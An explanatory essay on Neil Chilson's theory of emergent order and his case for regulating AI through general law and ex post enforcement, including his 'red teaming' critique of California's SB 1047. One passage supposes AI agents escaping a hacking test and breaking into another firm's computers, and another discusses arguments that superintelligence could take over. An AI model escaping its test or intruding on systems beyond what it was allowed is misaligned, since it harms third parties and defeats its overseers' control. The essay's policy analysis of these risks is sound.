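# Neil Chilson's case for emergent, bottom-up governance of AI

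## Emergent order and the argument of "Getting Out of Control"

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who works on technology policy. He holds that governments should deal with artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by applying general laws to particular harms, and should hesitate to design a special system of rules for it. That view rests on a theory of how complex systems work, which he set out in *Getting Out of Control* (2021). The book covers leadership in families and firms as well as in government, and Chilson has since applied its theory to AI.

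According to *About Neil*, a biography on the US Congress website, Chilson practiced telecommunications law before joining the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, in January 2014. He advised Maureen Ohlhausen, who became the agency's acting chairman, and was appointed acting chief technologist in July 2017, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Neil Chilson*. He then worked for the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, both part of the industrialist Charles Koch's philanthropic network, and for the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. He is now head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. Some of his outlook can be traced to his time at the FTC. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a 2014 article in which Ohlhausen called for "regulatory humility", and humility became one of the book's principles.

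The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit that aims to create the culture and policies in which new technologies can grow, according to Chilson and Smith's (2025) filing to the federal government, *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*. Its founder, Chris Koopman, earlier helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity. In the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, Koopman describes the institute's work as advocacy for businesses and innovators that do not exist yet, beginning with AI and energy.

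### Order that no one designed

Emergent order is a pattern or institution that arises from many separate actions without anyone designing or controlling the whole. The standard examples in "Getting Out of Control" are ant colonies, brains, cities and economies. An ant follows a few simple rules and has no picture of the colony. The colony's complex behavior comes from how the ants affect one another, so a biologist who studied only two or three ants would never find it. Chilson gave the Institute for Humane Studies a more familiar example, the wave in a sports stadium, which somebody starts and everyone can see but nobody steers.

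The important example for policy is a price. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave the classic version, asking the reader to suppose that one source of tin has disappeared or that somebody has found a new use for the metal. Buyers close to the event compete for the remaining tin, and its price rises. A distant manufacturer who knows only the new price either uses less tin or switches to another material. Switching raises demand for that material, so its price rises too, and its other users start looking for substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though no one has ordered them to and hardly any of them know why it became scarce. The outcome is the same whichever of the two causes was at work.

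Chilson tells a similar story about the metal band that holds the eraser on a pencil. Whether aluminum goes into pencils or cars depends on what millions of people would choose at the going prices, and the choices they face change from day to day.

### From scattered knowledge to influence

The book's argument starts from what economists call the knowledge problem, which is that the knowledge needed to plan a society is scattered among people and no one can gather it in one place. One of Hayek's examples is the shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week. A central office cannot get that knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter. People cannot put some of this knowledge into words. Chilson's example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a description.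 People reveal such know-how only by acting, so even a perfect survey would miss it.

People also respond to attempts to control them. In *More Than the Sum of the Parts*, a May 2026 podcast interview from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, Chilson and host Christopher Mitchell discussed US communications law, which sorts services into categories with different duties. Technology has blurred those categories, and lawyers on every side now argue for whichever category suits their client. Such responses set off others, and past a certain point nobody can predict the result in detail.

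Chilson concludes that leaders should seek influence instead of control. "There's very little we actually can control and that's okay," he said on The Federalist's *Can Government Keep Up With Big Tech* (2021). He argues that leaders gain influence by setting an example and by improving an institution's habits, above all the feedback from which its members learn whether something is working.

His best-developed example, from *True Leadership Requires Letting Go of Control* (Chilson, 2021), an essay adapted from the book, is General Stanley McChrystal's task force in Iraq. In Chilson's account, the task force kept losing time against a weaker enemy because senior command had to approve every major decision. McChrystal found that he was mostly rubber-stamping the advice of better-informed subordinates. He made sure that they understood the mission and shared information, then let them decide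 for themselves, and the task force sped up. The story is good evidence for delegation, but it only partly applies to law. McChrystal's teams shared his goals and he could have taken the power back, whereas a regulator cannot assume that a company shares its goals.

Influence can also be a form of power. Uitermark and Törnberg, in *Seeing Like a Platform*, argue that digital technology has brought a new picture of society as a living thing to be "herded and nudged" through infrastructure and algorithms. On their account, the language of complexity can serve people in power, and leaders who trade control for influence may keep much of their power.

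The book's final chapter reduces all this to six principles, which Chilson listed for the Institute for Humane Studies:

1. Expect complicated results, even from simple actions.
2. Don't try to control what you cannot.
3. Be humble.
4. Push decisions down, close to the important information.
5. Make yourself better, which also influences the people around you.
6. Learn from constraints, meaning habits and institutions, and choose them well.

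Chilson added the last two to prevent a kind of fatalism. A reader who accepts the first four could decide to sit back and watch, which he thinks would be a mistake because emergent order consists of what individuals do. The sixth also separates him from libertarians who see institutions only as limits on freedom.

### What Chilson takes from James C. Scott

Hayek explains why planners lack knowledge, and Chilson turns to the political scientist James C. Scott for what happens when they go ahead anyway. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) examined how governments make a society "legible", or readable from the center, by replacing varied local arrangements with standard ones such as permanent surnames, uniform measures and gridded streets. Chilson likes Scott's example of road names. People in Washington might call the road to Richmond the Richmond Road, while people in Richmond call it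 the DC Road. Each name tells local travelers where the road goes, but neither works on a map for general sale. The mapmaker uses a number instead, which helps strangers but doesn't tell locals where the road goes.

Chilson (2021), in *Seeing (Platforms) Like a State*, applied this to the internet. The paper treats the backlash against large technology companies as a symptom of growing legibility, because digital systems record far more of what people do than anyone could see before. Scott had traced the worst state failures to a combination of four conditions: a simplified picture of society, great confidence in redesigning it, a state strong enough to impose the design, and a public too weak to resist. Chilson advised governments and platforms to counter these conditions by simplifying less, changing things in small steps, limiting the power of the center, and giving people ways to push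 back. Chilson noted in *'Getting Out of Control' available September 23* that several of the book's policy ideas come from this paper.

Scott's criticism applies to any central designer, including a company. Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* cites several writers who use it against social media firms. Chilson partly agrees. When Mitchell argued that only active government steps could counter private concentration, naming Google and Meta, Chilson replied that the law should first identify an actual harm to people. His main worry about the companies' data was that the government could buy it.

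### The two case studies

Chilson tests the book's ideas on content moderation and privacy. Before the book came out, he outlined both cases in the Technology Policy Institute's *Does Big Tech Need its Own Regulator?* An earlier plan for the book included responses to COVID-19.

Chilson contrasts Facebook's content moderation with that of Reddit and Wikipedia. Facebook put a central team in charge of what billions of people may post. One set of rules cannot suit so many communities, and the team became the obvious target for politicians and interest groups. Public choice theory, which studies how officials respond to their own incentives, would predict this. Reddit leaves most rules to each community's moderators, and users who dislike them can go elsewhere. Chilson admits that harm still happens this way and that people must tolerate content that bothers them. He wants more experiments with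 this approach, and he thinks the First Amendment leaves the government little say over moderation.

The privacy case compares two kinds of law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act spell out in advance what companies must do with personal data. The FTC instead applies a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices to the facts of one company's conduct. Chilson prefers the FTC's method because of a distinction he also draws throughout his later work on AI.

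An ex ante rule is a requirement that people must meet before they act or before anyone comes to harm, such as a rule that a drug company must prove a medicine safe before selling it. Ex post enforcement holds someone responsible in court or before an agency after a harm or a violation, as when an injured patient sues the company. Legislators write both kinds of law in advance. The difference is when the state or a court examines the conduct. Other fields, including competition law, have the same dispute. The Mercatus Center reports an address by Christopher Yoo, a University of Pennsylvania professor, on the recent push to move competition law from ex post judgment toward ex ante regulation, with the EU's Digital Markets Act as the leading example.

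Chilson favors the ex post approach because of the knowledge problem. Someone writing a detailed code has to foresee a whole industry's future conduct, while a judge needs only the facts of one dispute and a general principle, which can then develop from case to case. He grants that a ruling settles one dispute without solving the problem for everyone, and that somebody usually has to suffer first, although the precedent does warn other companies. He also grants that detailed rules give businesses more certainty, at least until the technology changes.

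### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if nobody can control a complex system, it doesn't follow that the state should make no rules for it in advance, because an order that emerges without design can be good or bad. In a bank run, each depositor who hears a rumor has reason to withdraw money before the others do, and each withdrawal makes the rumor more believable. Eventually a bank that could have paid everyone, given time, collapses. Pollution also emerges without anyone directing it. A factory's prices reflect the cost of its coal but not the harm its smoke does to neighbors, so the price signal that worked well for tin is missing for smoke. In an arms race, two countries each buy weapons because the other does, and both end up poorer and no safer.

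Hayek's argument doesn't cover these cases. It explains how people who each know a little can coordinate, but the problem here is their incentives. Even a depositor who knows the bank is sound should withdraw her money if everyone else is withdrawing theirs.

Chilson acknowledges in his essay on leadership that emergent order "doesn't always produce attractive results", and Mitchell reminded him that the book describes widespread racism as a product of emergent order. Chilson answered that individuals must act. The book's example is Rosa Parks, whose refusal to give up a bus seat set off the Montgomery boycott. Mitchell objected that Parks was a trained activist who took part in a planned strategy, and Chilson readily conceded that the book oversimplifies the story and may draw the wrong lesson from it. The history doesn't fully support either side. City and state laws had required segregation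 on the buses, a federal court decision ended it there in 1956, and Congress banned it in hotels and restaurants in 1964. Individual courage mattered a great deal, but Chilson's answer gives no guidance on when the law should step in.

A second weakness in the inference is that markets themselves depend on enacted law. The price of tin can guide people only if somebody owns the tin and courts enforce the contracts. Hayek knew this. Econlib summarizes his view as one in which spontaneous order, his term for emergent order in society, rests on general rules. Chilson's own examples also involve such rules. He says the internet is emergent partly because it has simple rules at its core, the technical standards known as TCP/IP. He also praises Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, as a decentralizing force. Engineers wrote the standards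 and Congress passed the statute before most of today's websites existed. Some rules made in advance also need little foresight. Federal deposit insurance, which Congress created in 1933, calms depositors without requiring officials to guess which bank will face the next run.

Chilson replies that he never made the strong claim. He told Mitchell that neither approach is always better, that planning matters, and that the book is a "corrective" to the habit of reaching for a grand design. He also counts courts and general statutes among the bottom-up options, so government keeps a large role. This position is sensible but much weaker than the book's title suggests. It supports a presumption against detailed rules where facts are scattered and technology changes quickly. Whether the presumption holds in a given field depends on who has the relevant knowledge and whether a court could repair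 the damage afterward.

Both questions are hard to answer for a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Each new generation of models pushes the last one out of that category. The models are also general-purpose tools, so a developer cannot foresee every use. Chilson and Smith conclude that the law should regulate uses because, they say, models pose "no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes". If harm arises only in use, knowledge of it is spread among countless users and businesses, and the book's reasoning favors ex post enforcement. But the few companies that train such models and the scientists able to test them hold the important facts if a model can be dangerous before anyone applies it to a specific purpose. Hayek allowed that well-chosen experts might be best placed when the knowledge is scientific, though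 he added that somebody would still have to choose them.

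## What bottom-up governance of AI would consist of

To govern harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves, Chilson relies mostly on laws and agencies that already exist. *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024) explains the idea by comparing AI with electricity. The harm electricity can do in a home falls under tort law (which lets injured people sue for damages), the licensing of electricians, consumer protection law, product recalls and industry standards. Which of them applies depends on who was using the power and for what. Governments also regulate power plants and transmission lines, but only for the risks and unusual economics of generating and carrying power. Power plants aren't expected to prevent house fires caused by customers' bad repairs. Similarly, Chilson and Whitehair would limit rules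 on AI developers to the direct risks of developing a model.

### General law and sector rules

Chilson and Whitehair would tie the law to kinds of harm, such as injury, fraud and damage to property, because these change slowly while AI changes fast. They build on cases that existing law already covers. A lender that uses a model to discriminate against racial minorities, for example, breaks the law whatever software it runs.

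Case-by-case enforcement develops the law by applying general standards to one dispute at a time. *The Post-Chevron Case for More Case-by-Case* (2024) recommends that Congress use it more widely, with the FTC's consumer protection work as the model. The paper responds to *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Judges now resolve the ambiguity themselves, as *Farewell to the Two-Step* explains, so an agency that writes a broad rule under a vague statute runs a greater risk of losing in court. An agency that brings a single case asks the judge for much less. *The Post-Chevron Case* also addresses two complaints about the method, that companies cannot tell in advance what the law requires and that officials may choose their targets arbitrarily. It proposes structural safeguards, closer oversight by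 Congress and strong judicial review.

Those safeguards restrain the enforcer, but the method also needs substantial penalties, because a company that expects only an order to stop has little reason to be careful the first time. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*, the agency's chairman told Congress in April 2026 about a case over the distribution of intimate images without consent. The FTC won an injunction but could not collect what would have been millions of dollars, because the Supreme Court had ruled that the relevant section of the FTC's statute does not allow monetary remedies.

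Sector regulators handle fields with special dangers. At the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), Chilson said that American law has traditionally regulated software by its uses, and gave medical devices and cars as examples. Chilson and Smith would have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the highway safety agency confirm that their authority covers only such applications. A sector rule can then set an outcome, such as the share of tumors that scan-reading software must detect, and leave the technique to the manufacturer. If the rule instead prescribed a type of algorithm, it would become outdated when the algorithm did.

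### From injury to remedy

Representative Maxwell Frost pointed out at the same hearing that poorly designed AI systems can harm patients by misdiagnosing them. Suppose a small company builds a tool on a large developer's general-purpose model to read lung scans. A hospital buys the tool, which then misses a patient's tumor.

The law would have applied before the injury, since the FDA reviews many such tools as medical devices before anyone may sell them. That review is an ex ante rule, and Chilson treats device regulation as a good example of regulating by use. His programme is therefore less purely ex post than his general statements suggest. He objects mainly to ex ante rules for the general-purpose models these tools are built on.

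After the injury, the patient can sue the hospital for malpractice and the toolmaker for selling a defective product. Both have to hand over records, experts testify about what went wrong, and a court decides who pays. The FDA can seek a recall so that other hospitals stop using the tool, and the FTC can act if the company's advertising overstated the tool's accuracy. The judgment compensates the patient and gives other toolmakers and their insurers a reason to look for the same fault.

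This can fail in two ways. A patient may never learn that the scan showed a tumor, and so never sue. Or the small company may be unable to pay, which leaves the developer of the underlying model as the remaining defendant. Chilson and Smith want liability to rest on deployers, the firms that turn models into applications. They argue that fear of lawsuits would make developers severely limit their models and would favor large firms that can afford lawyers. They proposed a "negative liability" law to limit what developers owe for damage that third parties cause with a model. A few weeks later, in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) described the protection to Congress as covering third-party misuse.

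The two wordings give different results here because the hospital did not misuse anything. Under the first, the developer of a model with a hidden fault might escape liability, while under the second the patient could still sue. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, defended a White House plan for AI legislation partly because it keeps general tort law and gives companies no immunity. That position fits the programme better, because only the developer can repair a fault in the model itself, and a special exemption would weaken its reason to do so.

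### Testing, standards and patches

Chilson and Whitehair expect the market to prevent much harm before any court gets involved, because companies that sell bad products lose customers and reputation. Voluntary standards help buyers tell good products from bad. Chilson and Smith wanted to rename the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Standards Institute and fold it back into the federal standards agency. They argued that a body that makes controversial policy loses its authority on technical questions. The government later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Chilson and Smith also suggested a safe harbor that would exempt developers who follow a short list of practices from other state and federal requirements.

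Another of their proposals is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under temporary relief from some rules while regulators watch and learn. Utah already runs one, and its first agreement was with ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for teenagers. This is the proposal closest to Chilson's theory, because mistakes stay small and what regulators learn can inform the next version of the law.

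Voluntary disclosure may not reveal much. Bullock (2026) observes in *Congress Should Do Something* that California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and that Elon Musk's xAI complies with a cursory one. Illinois will require outside audits, but the companies will choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible, restrained only by the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit. If companies can meet legal requirements with so little effort, a company that would rather say little is unlikely to disclose more under voluntary ones.

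Security under a bottom-up system comes from continual patching. Somebody finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers issue a fix and users install it, so the program gets safer without anyone certifying it as perfect. This works as long as defenders usually find the flaws first. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. Such a model greatly helps defenders who get it early. But Winter and Bullock note that releasing one to everybody without warning would probably have been legal, so the defenders' head start depends on the developer's goodwill.

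### Open weights and competition

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish them, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify the model. Chilson and Whitehair see these open-weight models as a strong source of competition. Most firms can't afford to train a model from scratch, and published weights spare them that cost. Companies then compete on what they build with the model, and the developer finds it harder to charge a high price for the model itself. The Abundance Institute had its own reason to like open models, since it was building tools on one from the French company Mistral. That model was cheap and left the institute less dependent on companies whose policies it might criticize.

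Their evidence comes mostly from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. One survey they cite found open-source code in 96 percent of 1,607 commercial code bases, and another study put the total value of open-source software at more than $8 trillion. They also argue that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights, since a federal court held in 1996 that it protects publishing encryption source code. But people write and read source code, and nobody can read weights in that way, so a court might not extend the protection to weights.

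In his April 2025 testimony on competition, Chilson added figures for the whole industry. One map of AI and data companies showed 2,011 firms, 578 of them new since the previous edition. Eleven developers had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, and the largest cloud provider's market share had fallen from 33 to 30 percent. Chilson named overregulation as the main threat to this competition. He drew on the economist George Stigler's argument that established firms often shape regulation to keep rivals out, and he added that small firms are least able to afford compliance.

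Since then, competition at the top has stayed fierce but limited to a few companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind. Chilson was right that open models would keep pressure on the leaders. His count of companies is weaker evidence of competition at the frontier, because most of those firms build on existing models or supply tools and never train a leading model.

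Open weights also make continual patching harder. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can fix it for every user the same day. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch. Chilson and Whitehair would have the law treat open and closed models alike, which makes sense for punishing misuse but doesn't help fix flaws in copies people have already downloaded.

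### Fifty states and one market

Chilson and Smith reported that state legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills at the end of February 2025, and predicted over 1,000 by the end of the sessions. In both of his April testimonies, Chilson put the number at more than 900. The prediction proved correct, according to two later sources. *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, by the policy analyst Thierer, cites an article he co-wrote that May titled "1,000 AI Bills". *Who Regulates AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, also gives more than 1,000 for a single year.

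Those are counts of bills, most of which never become law, and Chilson told Congress that some of them were helpful and well targeted. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* sorted state bills by whether they regulate models or uses, and concluded that federal preemption would leave most of what states enact in place. That should reassure people who fear preemption, but it also means the raw count overstates the problem Chilson describes.

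Chilson has repeatedly asked Congress for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. This seems at odds with his wish to push decisions down. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that independent legislatures try more ideas than a single regulator would, and proposes a federal minimum that states may exceed. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, add that the states can evidently act while Congress seems unable to. Some conservatives also worry about preemption. A Fox News opinion article called the states "laboratories of democracy" and asked for narrow limits on the riskiest bills instead of blanket preemption.

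Chilson replies that an experiment has to stay in its laboratory. Developers train one model and offer it in every state, so they may have to build it to satisfy the strictest large state, whose voters then make policy for everyone else. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*. Chilson's argument has some support from Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado. According to Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Polis asked Congress to preempt laws like the one Colorado had passed in 2024, and the state's legislators later voted to delay that law.

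The reply works well for rules about how developers train models. It is much weaker for rules about how people use them, because a hospital in Ohio can follow Ohio's law without affecting patients in Texas. It also doesn't show that the national rule should be light. And state laws on frontier models have so far conflicted less than Chilson feared. Bullock finds the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially identical, though Illinois adds audits. The legislatures copied one another and reached something close to a common standard without a central designer, as a believer in emergent order might have hoped.

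Some of Chilson's methods are also hard to call bottom-up. He and Smith suggested that federal agencies spell out when a state's AI laws would cost it federal money, and that the government prioritize permits for projects in states with friendlier rules.

Congress has been slow to settle the question. The Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in 2025, hours before passing it. In December President Trump issued an executive order aimed at a single national policy (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In exchange, it would create federal reporting and auditing duties. The draft drew opposition from industry,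 civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock would accept directly replacing the three states' frontier laws with federal equivalents, but thinks courts would read the draft as blocking more than those laws. The dispute was still going in late November. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

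### Errors that nobody can undo

Ex post enforcement fails if nobody can repair the harm or if the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $500 million to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but that would be an ex ante rule.

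Chilson responds to fears of catastrophe mainly in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his review in Reason of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in that book that a superintelligent machine would pursue its own goals and kill everyone, so governments must stop the research. They define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Chilson objects that these are separate abilities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and a means of acting. He writes that language models only predict, and that engineers use traditional methods they can inspect to build the parts that plan and act.

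The rest of the review applies his theory of emergent order. Markets also predict and steer, nobody fully understands them, and they have made people rich. A superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to whatever it does. Some of these systems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no shortcut to finding out what they will do, so more intelligence would not bring complete control.

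The logical distinction is sound, but the description of AI agents is out of date. Developers now train models on long tasks and reward them for success, so much of the planning happens inside the trained model. The argument from complexity counts against the book's certainty that everyone will die. It is less reassuring about irreversible harm in general, because destroying something takes less control than steering it. Someone who released an engineered virus could cause such harm even though they could not predict how it would spread through society.

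Winter and Bullock distrust early regulation much as Chilson does, citing, for example, a 1992 law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They oppose requiring companies to prove a model safe before building it. But they think "let the market handle it" tacitly assumes AI will stay fairly ordinary. Heavy regulation of nuclear power may have been a mistake, they write, yet hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to the military, the government will step in, and will do it badly if it has not prepared.

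Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality," which means avoiding heavy rules now while spending freely on the ability to write good ones later. Companies would report test results and security measures to the government, employees could disclose serious dangers without losing their jobs, and outside auditors would check companies' claims. Officials would also gain experience by testing models themselves. Winter and Bullock say the burden would be small. An earlier federal reporting proposal, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They want to start early because hiring experts and setting up secure channels takes years.

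The plan answers part of the knowledge problem, because an agency can get test results from a handful of developers even though it can't collect what millions of users know. Chilson could still object that an agency built to gather information will look for reasons to use its power. The plan depends on officials waiting for good evidence before they act.

If a company were testing its AI agents' hacking skills and the agents escaped the test and broke into another firm's computers, both sides could cite the incident.

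Chilson could point out that the defendant and victim would be known, and that a court could examine what precautions the developer took. His critics could answer that the agents did the damage during a test, before any customer had used them. That would be hard to reconcile with his and Smith's claim that models pose no inherent risk to consumers until someone puts them to a specific purpose. The electricity comparison fits this case better, because it leaves room for rules about the direct risks of developing a model. Chilson and Whitehair expected those rules to be light, since developing a model is physically much safer than generating power. A break-in of this kind would still be a direct risk of development, and a duty to report such incidents would be a light rule.

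## Testing AI laws for misuse: the example of California's SB 1047

Even a light rule needs someone to enforce it, and Chilson distrusts enforcers because of their incentives, apart from the knowledge problem. An official who knew everything about an industry could still use the law to build a career. Public choice theory studies such incentives, and *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson, 2024) turns it into a method for testing bills.

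AI companies already "red-team" their models: testers try to misuse the system as an adversary would, and engineers then fix the weaknesses the testers find. Chilson thinks laws need red-teaming even more, because engineers can usually update a model quickly while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. His example was SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that was close to its final votes in the summer of 2024.

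### How to red-team a bill

Chilson gives no checklist, but legislative red teaming, as he practices it, comes down to five steps:

1. List the people who will use the statute. For SB 1047 they include prosecutors, regulators, auditors, disgruntled employees, rival companies, and criminals who want to shift the blame.
2. Work out what each of them would gain by using it.
3. Find the elastic words, such as "reasonable" and "material".
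4. Play out the worst plausible use of those words by someone with a motive to stretch them.
5. Redraft the bill to rule that use out.

Legislators gain most from passing a bill, because they can then tell voters they did something about the problem. Enforcers gain from winning cases, and a case against a famous defendant helps their careers more. Enforcers don't always need to convince a judge, because many defendants settle, and an official who files an ambitious case may have moved to another job before the court decides it.

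Settling can make sense even for a company that expects to win. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of winning, a trial would cost it $20 million, and losing would cost another $50 million. Going to trial would cost $25 million on average, so settling for $15 million is cheaper. The agency then announces a victory, and no judge decides whether it read the law correctly. Chilson writes that the FTC settles the overwhelming majority of its cases over unfair or deceptive practices.

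Chilson accuses AI safety advocates of testing models for misuse but not their own bills. One exception was *A major flaw in SP1047 re APTs and sophisticated threat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which pointed out that hackers could get into an AI company through the auditor SB 1047 would have required it to hire.

### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, along with expensive modifications of such models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, went through its near-final text in *Guide to SB 1047*. Before training, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut down every copy of the model it controlled. The developer also had to test the model before release, publish the protocol with any secrets removed, hire an outside auditor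 every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also included a general duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or other grave harms of "comparable severity". If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

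Legislators dropped the earlier drafts' plan for a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, which could have set requirements for developers to meet before releasing a model. They also dropped criminal penalties, fees on developers, and a clause that could have covered smaller models with similar performance. Chilson had opposed the bill from the start but called the new version much less authoritarian. He said supporters had dismissed many of the concerns behind these changes as fanciful.

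Some of the changes, however, responded to misreadings. A red team that misreads a bill can weaken it without fixing a real flaw. Opponents claimed, for example, that developers would have to prove their models safe. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the bill at that point required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", probably a lower standard. Chilson also misread the bill. He wrote that a state board could redefine which models it covered "without clear limits", but the board could change only the number of operations. Extending the bill to models that cost less than $100 million would have required a new law.

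### A consent order for a whole industry

Chilson compared SB 1047 to an FTC consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts conditions on its future conduct, typically for twenty years. Both combine a broad legal standard with written procedures, audits, record keeping and incident reports. But he said a consent order follows an alleged violation, binds only the accused company, and generally keeps the same terms, whereas California officials could have kept changing their guidance on how to comply with SB 1047. He concluded that the bill resembled a consent order for all large developers, "enacted on the presumption that the industry is already guilty".

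The complaint about guilt is weak. A fire code also binds every building owner before any fire, and nobody takes it as an accusation. The complaint about guidance is only partly right, since developers had to consider the guidance but did not have to follow it. (The state's rules for auditors would have been binding.)

Chilson's example of enforcement under a consent order is more worrying. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 50 million Facebook profiles through a researcher, who broke Facebook's terms by sharing it. He says there is no evidence that this injured any user. But Facebook was already under a consent order, so the FTC could search its procedures for missteps, and the company settled for $5 billion. Under SB 1047, every large developer would have had procedures on file for a prosecutor to search.

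### The failed software update

In Chilson's main scenario, set in 2030, a security company called MobHit sends out an update that stops millions of California computers from starting. The failure hits airlines and a power company and causes $400 million in damage. One woman suffers severe kidney damage because her home dialysis machine stops working. MobHit had checked the update with a small subcontractor's tool, which relied partly on Clod, a large model made by Anthropomorphic. Neither the tool nor MobHit's own review caught the error.

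An ambitious prosecutor would choose Anthropomorphic as the defendant because it is rich and famous. MobHit didn't develop the model, so SB 1047 fits it badly, and the subcontractor has little money. In an ordinary lawsuit, a plaintiff needs a plausible case before demanding the defendant's internal records. But Anthropomorphic has already given the state a good deal of information, and the prosecutor can start by looking for mistakes in it.

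Suppose there are none. The prosecutor still needs a critical harm, and the $400 million in damage is below the bill's $500 million threshold. But the definition also includes other grave harms of "comparable severity", and $400 million is arguably comparable. The bill excluded harm done by a larger piece of software if the model did not materially contribute, but the prosecutor argues that Clod did contribute, by missing the error. The remaining question is whether Anthropomorphic took reasonable care, and the best evidence that it didn't is the disaster itself. Chilson concludes that after any serious incident prosecutors would treat the developer as liable, whatever the facts.

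A court could well reject this argument. The harms the bill named involved weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and acts by a lightly supervised model that would be crimes if a person committed them. Missing a bug in somebody else's code is a different kind of harm, however much damage it causes. But Chilson may have overlooked an easier route for the prosecutor. The penalty clause, as Mowshowitz quotes it, required only a violation that injured someone or damaged property. If the prosecutor could show that Anthropomorphic had been careless about catastrophic risks, and that this carelessness led to the failed update, the size of the damage might not have mattered.

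Supporters answered that reasonable care was not a new duty, and Brookings pointed out that tort law already requires it of AI developers. It means taking sensible precautions, not preventing every accident. The bill also listed evidence for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. A careful developer would therefore have had a documented defense. Mowshowitz thought it would be worse to use strict liability, under which only the harm matters, or a government checklist. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* conceded that courts or regulators might be too aggressive, but weighed that against the danger of having no safety law.

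The two sides disagreed less about the bill's effects than about whether those effects were good. Mowshowitz also expected that the published protocols and the attorney general's power to sue would make careless companies easier to catch, and he wanted that. In the comments on the guide, a skeptic predicted that California's supreme court would read the bill in whatever way seemed politically convenient. Mowshowitz was confident that the court would follow the text and offered to bet on it. He may have been right about the court, but it would not rule on a case that a company had settled.

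### An official who wants to stop AI

In Chilson's other scenario, which doesn't require an accident, the officials in charge want to halt AI development. An early draft required developers to certify a model's safety to the new agency before training it. Officials could have announced that training must wait until they accepted the certificate, turning a filing requirement into a licensing system. The later draft only required developers to submit a copy of their protocol. Chilson thought officials could still open an investigation as soon as the copy arrived, demand more information, and ask a court to stop development in the meantime. They might also issue guidance that reasonable care rules out publishing a model's weights.

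The change from certifying to sending a copy shows how a redraft can remove an opportunity for abuse. How much danger remained depended on the courts. Brookings reported that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The text Mowshowitz quotes is less reassuring. It put a similar limit on the large penalties but listed injunctions (court orders to act or stop) separately, though a judge would still have had to grant one.

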